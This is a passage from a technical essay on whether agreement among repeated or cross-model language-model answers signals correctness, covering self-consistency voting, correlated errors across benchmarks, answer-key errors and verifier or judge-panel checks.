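Tan and colleagues' questions mostly test recall. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on harder problems, using 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected for a course. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For each assigned question, each student drew 50 samples from each of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or 50 with each of two kinds of prompt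 from a single version, all at a temperature of 1.

For each set of 50 samples, Ding recorded the share that agreed with the most common answer and whether that answer was right. The rank correlation between the two was positive for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but it was weak, between 0.20 and 0.59. (It would be 0 if agreement were unrelated to correctness.)

The largest of the three models gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency was a poor indicator of whether they were correct. The table gives the results on GPQA as percentages of sets of 50 samples.

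| Model | At least 80% agreement | Majority right, overall | Majority right, given at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing first | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

When at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. We can infer from the same figures that it was wrong about 65% of the time when fewer agreed. Errors were therefore less common with high agreement, but a program that accepted such answers without further checks would still be wrong on nearly half of them. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the error rate was 28% with high agreement and about 62% with lower agreement.

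The students did not record which release of each model they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed releases. GPT-4.1 again repeated its own answers more often than the mini version did, but was no more accurate. The answer keys to some questions may also be ambiguous or wrong, in which case a model that repeats the right answer is marked wrong every time.

Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from different companies, both missed 15 of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as Ding expected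 by chance.

Wrong samples may agree because something links the calls, or because each call separately tends toward the same wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to distinguish these explanations using Ding's data. For each question, they took the frequency of each answer from other students' samples and simulated 50 independent draws. On GPQA, wrong simulated votes showed 81% to 93% as much agreement as wrong real votes. On AIME the figure was 59% to 78%, but the gap disappeared when they let the frequencies vary between students, who had written their own prompts. In a new test on five open models, independent draws reproduced practically all of the agreement, so calls can fail together even when little links them.

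### More samples

Extra samples identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples with that of a single sample on each question, using small models from two families. Voting reduced accuracy on most of the hard science questions. The paper also tests two signals that might help a program decide when to skip the vote, how strongly the samples agree and how uncertain the model is about each token, but neither prevented the loss of accuracy.

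In this comparison, a question counts as harmed if voting lowers the chance of a right answer at all, so average accuracy can rise even when most questions are harmed. For example, if voting lowers that chance from 10% to 0% on each of six questions and raises it from 60% to 100% on each of four others, average accuracy rises from 30% to 40%.

More samples can also help with detection, because they reveal less common answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured the semantic entropy of programs that GPT-4o wrote for 175 coding problems. The average rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, then grew much more slowly. Some of that rise is inevitable, since five samples can't form more than five groups. Because of the rise, a threshold chosen for five samples will raise too many alarms with thirty.

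The best number of samples also differs between questions. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* shows that the error of voting over a set of questions follows a power law, so each doubling of the number of samples brings a smaller absolute gain. It recommends using more of a limited number of samples on difficult questions. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once enough answers agree. The rule used an average of about 20 samples per question and reached the same error rate as 50. Agreement can therefore reduce the number of calls even where it is too weak to justify trusting an answer.

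Sampling one question many times gives very little information about a model's reliability on other questions. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) measured how much more alike calls on the same question are than calls on different questions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was 0.44 on GSM8K and 0.48 on AIME. By the formula for the effective number of votes, even unlimited calls on one question carry only about as much information about the model's average behaviour as two calls on different questions. The paper recommends one call per question when the budget is fixed.

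They also examined stopping rules that certify an answer once the votes for it are statistically convincing. On AIME, such a rule certified an answer to 24% of the questions, although the leading answer received less than half of the samples on average. The certificate is valid for the individual question, but it only means that the model gives this answer more than half the time, so a wrong answer that the model gives consistently would easily pass.

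### Higher temperatures

Raising the temperature makes the samples vary more, but it rarely helps much to expose repeated errors. The sampling formula shows why. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the wrong one has a score 3 points higher than the right one. At a temperature of 0.5, ten samples all return the wrong answer 98% of the time. This falls to 62% at a temperature of 1 and 45% at 1.2.

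That looks like progress, but right answers with the same lead would vary just as much and raise false alarms. The temperature also never reverses the order of the two answers, so a large enough vote still returns the wrong one. (When a model reasons in writing first, the effect is less predictable, because a different token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning.)

Experiments support this. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, the samples generally all had the same meaning less often, but the AUROC did not improve consistently, and the best temperature depended on the dataset. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 at temperature 0.6, 0.83 at 0.8 and 0.82 at 1.0. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87.

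### Reworded questions

Rewording the question between calls applies the older idea of data diversity, and it can change which answer has the highest score. The order of the options may matter too. Ding shuffled the four options of 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and the mini version's for 35%. Some of the high agreement in the main experiment therefore came from an option's position in the list. A program that shuffles the options between calls would turn errors caused by position into disagreements at no extra cost.

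In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reworded each question in several ways, sampled replies, and computed entropy over them. Their detector beat strong alternatives on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. But they also changed how they grouped the replies, so the overall result doesn't show how much the rewording contributed.

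*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) replaces or neutralises individual keywords and measures how the model's preference between answers shifts. This can work even if all the ordinary samples are the same, because a strong dependence on one keyword may be a warning sign. Arithmetic errors may not depend on keywords in this way, according to the paper.

Rewording a question can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to get it wrong. They found many questions that a model answers correctly as first worded and incorrectly when paraphrased. Their system searches for harmful paraphrases, so this doesn't show how often ordinary rewording causes errors. Such cases cause more false alarms in a program that flags any difference between answers, and can cause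 wrong answers in one that takes a majority vote.

Many errors persist when the prompt is reworded. Ding's students wrote their own prompts, and an average of 2.5 students tested each question under a given condition. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked, meaning that at least 80% of the samples agreed and no more than 30% were right. In the earlier study of 224 programming problems, rewording the prompt also hardly reduced shared failures. Rewording seems to help when an error depends on the form of the question, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned or correct one it learned wrongly.

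### A million steps without an error

Repeated calls work best when errors are mostly random and the program can take a vote among the answers before errors accumulate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempt the whole puzzle at once usually succeed with up to five or six disks and fail beyond that.

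Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The program passes these to the next call, so the model never has to keep track of a long history of moves.

For each move, the program keeps sampling until one reply has k more votes than any other. Suppose a call is right with probability p and always gives the same wrong reply otherwise. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right reply k ahead, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong reply k ahead. The sequence that favours the right reply is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely, so these are the odds of a correct decision. The probability of getting all s steps right is then

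P = (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

If each call is right 99% of the time, a run without voting would make about 10,500 errors. With k = 3, the odds of a correct decision are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. That leaves an average of 1.08 wrong decisions in the whole run and a 34% chance of none. With k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the chance of a run with no wrong decisions is 98.9%. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 raises the average number of calls per step only from about 3.1 to 4.1.

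The program also discards replies that are too long or don't follow the required format, and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to write at length or garble its output. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding malformed replies had little effect on the average error rate, but it clearly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Repairing their format would have kept those replies in the vote.

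With GPT-4.1 mini and k = 3, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This is the strongest result for duplicate calls, but the conditions were favourable. The prompt contained a complete strategy, and the program could compare the replies exactly. Errors also rarely recurred. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times.

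The formula assumes that p is the same for every step and above 50%. If the model is wrong more often than right on a step, voting makes an error on that step more likely. With p = 0.4, the right move wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% of the time with k = 4. One such step is enough to make a perfect run unlikely, however reliable the other million are. When the wrong replies differ, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common.

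Step 10,241 came close to breaking the assumption. It took 18 votes, while nearly all the others took only a few. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some replies misread the list of disks on one peg, took the bottom disk for the top one, and moved disk 13 onto that peg instead. They differed only in where they put disk 13 in the resulting list. Because the program compared positions as well as moves, it counted them as two answers and didn't combine their votes. Comparing only the moves would have pooled them. A simple check of the rules would have rejected both, since disk 13 can't go on top of disk 2, the top disk on that peg.

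## Comparisons of errors across many different models

A builder can send the second call to another company's model to catch the mistakes that the first model makes every time. This helps only if the two models rarely give the same wrong answer. Public leaderboards are convenient for checking this because they hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. But answer keys and grading programs also contain errors, and some striking evidence of shared failure turned out to come from those errors.

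### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face and one, called HELM, by Stanford University. Both draw on MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. For each pair of models, they picked out the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. (Overall agreement would be a poor measure, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right.)

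| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same, if wrong options were chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

The random level is lower for Hugging Face because over 80% of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the three wrong options on a question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the errors, two models that err independently will match 54% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the 60% agreement on HELM could therefore come from tempting options, without the models being similar in any other way.

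Some pairs of models gave almost identical answers when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors, which is unsurprising because one is a version of the other that can also read images. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of theirs. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, and their answers differed on only about four of these. A company that paid for both models to check one against the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, which publishes the answers question by question, gives both models an accuracy of 77.99%.

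Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with high agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. According to the fitted coefficients, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. The corresponding figures for Hugging Face are 40%, 45% and 39%, which is a much weaker trend in the same direction.

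If the trend holds, it is a problem for anyone building a redundant system, because the accurate models are the ones worth paying for. The HELM figures also suggest that buying from a second company does little by itself to make the errors different.

The third dataset had no answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They then subtracted the human rating from each model's rating. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because a human rating that is too low raises the difference for every model.

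They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Not all of that difference is error, since every firm ought to reject an unqualified applicant. But a qualified applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way can't avoid the problem by applying to another firm.

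### Adjusting for accuracy

The share of joint errors in which models give the same wrong answer doesn't reflect how often joint errors happen. Goel and colleagues (2025) proposed a similarity measure that covers all the questions. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options instead of only its final choice.

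The usual way to adjust for accuracy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both are right 81% of the time and they share a wrong answer another 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of the questions, they exceed the expected agreement by 6.7 points out of a possible 18.7, which gives a similarity of 0.36. For two models that are each right on 60% of questions, the expected agreement is 41.3%. If they actually agree on 62%, their similarity is 0.35. The two pairs are about equally similar relative to chance, even though their raw agreement differs by 26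 points.

Probabilities matter when a model's top two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose one model gives 1,380.00 a probability of 51% and 980.00 a probability of 49%, and another model reverses these probabilities. Their top answers differ, but their probabilities are almost the same. Answers drawn at random from each model would match about half the time, as they would if both models gave 1,380.00 a probability of 51%.

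With this stricter measure, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two groups have now found this trend with different measures, although both measures use the answer key to identify mistakes.

### Marking one model by another's answers

To see what an unreliable key does, Kim and colleagues replaced the key with a model. They took the most accurate HELM model from each company as a judge and marked all the others by whether they agreed with it. A model gains credit under this scheme when it shares a wrong answer with the judge, and loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong:

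judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose the judge is right on 85% of questions and marks another model's answer correct when it matches its own. A weaker model is right on 75%, including 5% where the judge is wrong, so both are wrong on 10%. If their answers match on 60% of those, the weaker model gains 6 points from wrong answers marked correct and loses 5 from right answers marked wrong, so it scores 76%. A stronger model is right on 90%, including 8% where the judge is wrong, so both are wrong on 7%. At the same 60% match rate, it gains 4.2 points and loses 8, so it scores about 86%.

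In the experiment, too, each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself and lowered the scores of more accurate ones, which narrows the gap in scores between the best models and the rest. Some judges also greatly inflated the scores of other models from their own company. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers, which works as long as those answers are right.

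### Seventeen questions that no model could get right

The main finding of Chen's study of 67 models from 21 providers had to be corrected for this reason. The first version, from June 2026, reported that all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 questions (5.2%) from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. That rate would have been strong evidence of a common-mode failure across the industry.

Chen withdrew that result in September. According to *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), the web page that accompanies the study, an audit traced all 17 questions to evaluation errors. One had a truncated answer, and the other 16 had grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. The corrected count is 0 of 330.

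The fault was thus in the comparator, which marked every model's answers. Statistically, the result looked just like a shared blind spot. The models seemed to fail together far more often than their pairwise correlations predicted, and the gap widened as Chen added models, as it does in the earlier Pool B. This pattern shows that the failures have a common cause, but identifying that cause requires reading the questions.

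The audit changed the results on other benchmarks too. After it, Chen's samples from GPQA, competition programming, AIME and a harder set of mathematics problems contained no question that every model got wrong. One such question remains among the 124 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and raters working blind judged it ambiguous too. The first version had also reported that all the models failed the same ten of 79 GPQA questions once the answer options were removed. Most of those ten made no sense without their options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that still made sense, although all the models failed the same four under the strictest grading rule, which required five judge models to agree.

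These zeros are encouraging but limited evidence. With no failures in 330 questions, the true all-wrong rate on such problems could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Some of the right answers may also be luck, since if all 67 models guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would almost certainly be right. Lucky guesses are less likely on the questions without options. A builder who uses three models also gets no benefit when the only model with the right answer is one of the other 64.

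The best single model solved 98.8% of the MATH-500 questions, so even a perfect method for choosing among all 67 models' answers could have added at most 1.2 percentage points on that sample.

### How a wrong key imitates a shared error

A grading program that rejects every answer is fairly easy to spot once someone looks. Ordinary mislabelled questions are harder to find, and they affect accurate models most.

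In this example, two models answer a test of four-option questions, and the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions. The models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The table compares a weak pair of models with a strong pair.

| | Weak pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model really wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Each model marked wrong | 41% | 8% |
| Both marked wrong | 18% | 3% |
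| Same option when both are marked wrong | 36% | 89% |
| Phi | 0.03 | 0.35 |

With a correct key, the last two rows would be 33% and 0 for both pairs. The strong models appear to share errors because both give the right answer to mislabelled questions and are marked wrong. These questions account for about 92% of the strong pair's joint errors but only 13% of the weak pair's. Adjusting for accuracy doesn't remove the effect, since the similarity formula above gives 0.02 for the weak pair and 0.35 for the strong pair.

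Stanford AI Lab reports that as many as 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were ambiguous, had a wrong answer in the key or had a grading problem. After the set was revised, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top among the models tested.

Label errors would therefore produce a trend like the one Kim and Goel found, in which more accurate models appear to have more similar errors. Nobody appears to have repeated either analysis on corrected labels, so it is only an inference that label errors contributed to the trend. They are unlikely to explain all of it. If 3% of HELM's questions are mislabelled and a pair of models is marked wrong together on 15%, mislabelling accounts for at most a fifth of the joint errors. If the two models gave the same answer on all of those but on only a third of the rest, they would agree on 47% of their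 joint errors, well below the observed average of 60%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) came closest to testing directly how label errors affect error correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a study of judge models that choose the better of two replies. When they reversed between 1% and 10% of the reference labels, the average error correlation among ten judges built from small open models rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But these judges were right just 63% of the time, and label errors should have little effect on the correlation between such weak models.

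The same study found a correlation of 0.56 among three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Label errors could explain this. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 3.3% of pairs, each would appear to be wrong on 8% and the correlation would be 0.56. The same assumptions give a correlation of about 0.1 between a strong judge and a weak one, and Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07. This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because blind spots that only strong judges share could also produce these numbers. Having people relabel the pairs that all three strong judges appeared to get wrong would help distinguish the two explanations.

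### Reading the shared errors

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) assigns every apparent mistake to the model, the grader or the benchmark, and counts only the first group against the model. A grader error occurs when the model's answer is correct but in an equivalent form that the grading program doesn't recognise. A benchmark error occurs when the reference solution is wrong or the question omits an assumption needed to settle the answer.

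*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in GSM8K and in the MMLU-Pro answer key reappeared in later benchmarks built from them, sometimes in many variants. Two studies that use different benchmarks may therefore count the same wrong label twice.

A quick way to look for wrong labels is to find those that all the models reject. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tried this with three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option and the key gave a different one. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Because the models may share mistakes, the researchers treat the 134 questions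 as candidates for human review, not as confirmed labeling errors.

They also describe a bug with the opposite effect, which hid questions where models shared a wrong answer. An early version of their software sometimes filled in a model's answer from the answer key, and fixing this multiplied the number of such questions by eleven.

Using agreement among models to find bad labels is circular unless a person checks the labels. Agreement is good evidence of a bad label if models seldom share mistakes, but shared mistakes are usually measured by assuming that the labels are correct. In Kim's HELM data, none of the 71 models matched the answer key on one question about election law. The key's answer is D, but five of the six answers that Stanford AIMS Lab displays are B. These counts alone don't show whether the models misunderstood the law or the key is wrong.

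Reading the answers doesn't always show whether models made the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines science questions on which four models all gave the same answer and the answer key disagreed. On one question, the models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ/mol and the key had 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity per gram instead of per mole. The paper counts this as a shared mistake, but a comparator that converted units would have accepted the answer. On another, all four models calculated 2,500 revolutions and the key had 3,536. Converting units can't explain that difference, so this looks more like a real shared error, which the paper attributes to a common modelling assumption.

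A model's wrong answer may have little to do with what it knows. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* examined 45 attempts by three reasoning models at 15 competition problems. Eight of the 11 errors occurred because the model reached its output limit before it finished. In only two did models reach the same wrong answer through the same invalid step, though with so few errors, the true share of such cases could be anywhere from 2% to 52%. An output limit that cuts off every replica is still a common-mode failure, but a builder can fix it by raising the limit, and may not fix it by changing supplier.

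### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A test outside the usual English-language benchmarks found even higher agreement. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 got 257 questions right (84.3%), while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 276 (90.5%).

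A simple vote gives the weakest model, which scored 0.577, as much weight as the strongest, so weaker models that share a mistake can outvote the best one. A builder might prefer to use Gemini alone, but its lead on this test may not carry over to other legal work.

An assistant, a specialist and a committee reviewed each question, and the reviewers edited 93% of the questions before approval. Most areas of law had only one specialist, and no second expert tested the answer key by answering the questions independently. Some answers in the key may therefore be wrong, but such mistakes can't explain most of the weaker models' errors. The best model disagreed with the key on 29 questions and the weakest on 129, so the best model agreed with the key on at least 100 of the questions that the weakest missed.

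The multiple-choice format also limits what we can infer from the 87% about written advice. Manrique and colleagues set free-text questions too, on which no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the scoring methods differ, but a free-text answer can be wrong in many more ways than the three that a multiple-choice question allows.

### Forecasts and events nobody could foresee

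*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in forecasting real events. Each model gave the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only marginally more informative than consulting one.

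The trouble is that the outcome enters every model's error. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is far too low. Suppose each event really has a 30% chance, and the forecasts of two models scatter around 30% independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and each model's own misjudgement has a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two models' errors is then

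0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84.

This is higher than the 0.77 Spiro found, although the two models share no misjudgement. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1.

The scores of human forecasters on Metaculus give a rough idea of how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from surprises, meaning events that nobody with the forecasters' information could have foreseen. The community's Brier score, which is the average squared error of its forecasts, was 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183 (lower is better). Surprises contribute at most 0.084, because the community's score also includes its own misjudgements. The variance of each model's errors is about 0.16 once its average bias is removed. If the models' misjudgements are unrelated to the surprises, surprises can account for a correlation of up to 0.084/0.16, or about 0.5. At least 0.25 of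 the correlation would then come from something else the models share.

Part of the remainder may reflect missing information rather than bad judgement. The community could follow the news while a question was open, whereas each model received only the question and some background, so all three models may have missed events that the community expected. Some models may also have been trained on text that revealed the outcomes. Spiro therefore removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation stayed at 0.78. But this filter removes only successes. On the remaining questions, the models' Brier scores were 0.212 to 0.248, not much better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Forecasts that contain so little information will have strongly correlated errors whether or not the models share a bias.

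The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared tendency. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A further test would compare each model's forecast with the community's forecast instead of the outcome. This would remove the effect of surprising outcomes, and any remaining correlation would show how far the models depart from informed human opinion in the same way.

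### How 60% and 9.6% can both be right

Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model repeated 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. This is much lower than the 60% agreement on HELM, but the two studies count different things.

Kim's percentage covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out every case in which the second model was right and a comparison would have caught the error. Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, so their figure includes those cases and is lower as a result. They also required the second model to repeat the wrong answer consistently, while the leaderboards record only one answer per question.

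Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A is wrong on 100 questions. Model B is also wrong on 40 of them, and on 24 of those it gives the same wrong answer as A. By Kim's measure, agreement is 24 out of 40, or 60%. Suppose also that on 40% of those 24 questions, B would repeat that answer in every sample. B then consistently makes the same error as A on 9.6% of the 100 questions. One pair of models can therefore produce both results.

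The answer format widens the gap between the figures. Tan and colleagues compared free-text answers, and two wrong free-text answers match by chance less often than two wrong choices among four options. The choice of models also affects the gap, because Tan and colleagues' second model was much larger than their first, while Kim's averages include closely related models and models of every size.

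For the invoice program, the relevant number in this example is 24%, rather than 60% or 9.6%, because that is how often a single call to B gives the same wrong answer when A is wrong. The comparator therefore misses 24 of A's 100 errors. A builder can measure this share by running both models on invoices with known amounts and counting how many of the first model's errors the second repeats. Someone should then read those invoices, in case the recorded amount is wrong.

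## Experiments in which other models check an answer

Counting how often two models fail together shows what a check between them could catch. Other experiments run the check itself. In some, a second model answers the same question and a program compares the two answers. In others, a panel of models reads a text and votes on a verdict.

### Calling a second model when the samples partly agree

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, first estimated how well errors can be detected from one model's samples alone. They trained a small neural network to predict errors from a table showing how well each sampled answer matched every other. The network's AUROC is roughly the best that any formula could achieve with such a table, and the best existing methods already came close to it, so replacing semantic entropy with another formula would gain little. Adding samples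 from a second model, the verifier, clearly raised this limit, sometimes even when the verifier was the weaker model.

Sampling a second model for every question is expensive. Their detection method calls it only when the first model's own samples agree to a middling degree:

1. The program draws ten answers from the first model at a temperature of 1. A small language model estimates how far each answer implies each of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. One minus the average is the inconsistency of the answers.
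2. If the inconsistency is below a lower threshold, the program accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the program flags an error.
3. Between the two thresholds, the program draws ten answers from the verifier and measures how inconsistent they are with the first model's ten. It flags an error if this figure exceeds a third threshold.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of open models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the results with Llama-3-70B as the verifier, averaged over the models it checked.

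| Question set | Largest gain in AUROC | Questions sent to the verifier for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

The program could skip only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls if it were to keep nearly all of the gain. It could skip more than half of them and keep 70% of the gain, but the verifier may still account for most of the cost. If the verifier is ten times as large as the first model, calling it on 40% of questions makes the check about five times as expensive as sampling the first model alone.

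One of their examples shows why the savings are limited. Asked who first sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama-3-70B named Elkie Brooks in nine answers out of ten. The verifier, Mixtral, gave the right name, Chris Rea, all ten times. The inconsistency score was 0.92 between the two models but only 0.18 within Llama's own answers. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the program would have accepted Elkie Brooks without calling Mixtral. Self-consistent errors score close to 0, so the program would almost never send them to the verifier, although they most need checking.

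The method also needs labelled data to set its thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400 questions with answers marked by GPT-4, and the thresholds worked almost as well on other questions from the same set. When a much smaller, weaker Llama model checked Llama-3-70B, more calls improved detection up to a point and then made it worse.

### Other signs of disagreement

A verifier doesn't have to write an answer of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has it read the first model's answer and measures how improbable it finds the tokens. The measure is perplexity, which for n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

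(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a verifier is given the chair invoice, and its most likely answer is 980.00. It might give the three tokens of "1,380.00" probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 1, for a perplexity of 3.8. If it had the same tendency to return the total, it would give all three tokens high probabilities, and the perplexity would be close to 1. Unlike the cross-model probe described earlier, this score needs no training on labelled answers, though a builder would still want some labelled answers to choose an alarm threshold. The paper suggests passing the question to a stronger model when the score is high.

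Disagreement from a damaged copy of the same model is much less informative. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a model stored at different numerical precisions. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the uncertainty of the 8-bit copy alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.68. Comparing it with a less precise copy improved detection a little, and changing the order of the answer options improved it more. Disagreement with a 3-bit copy had an AUROC of only 0.41, which is worse than chance. The 3-bit copy answered almost at random, so it disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers.

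*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testbed that runs many models on the same software tasks. Its developers found the first wrong translation that had slipped through their checks when a second model, which they were trying out for cost reasons, gave a different result. Even between good models, a difference is a reason to check for a mistake but doesn't prove there is one, because two different programs can both be correct.

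### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli measured how far agreement among a panel of models can be trusted. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. For these three datasets, 100 people labeled each item, and Kohli counted the most common label as right. On a fourth, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two replies. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset.

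| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority of the panel right | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge right | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority right if votes were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, which is well within chance.

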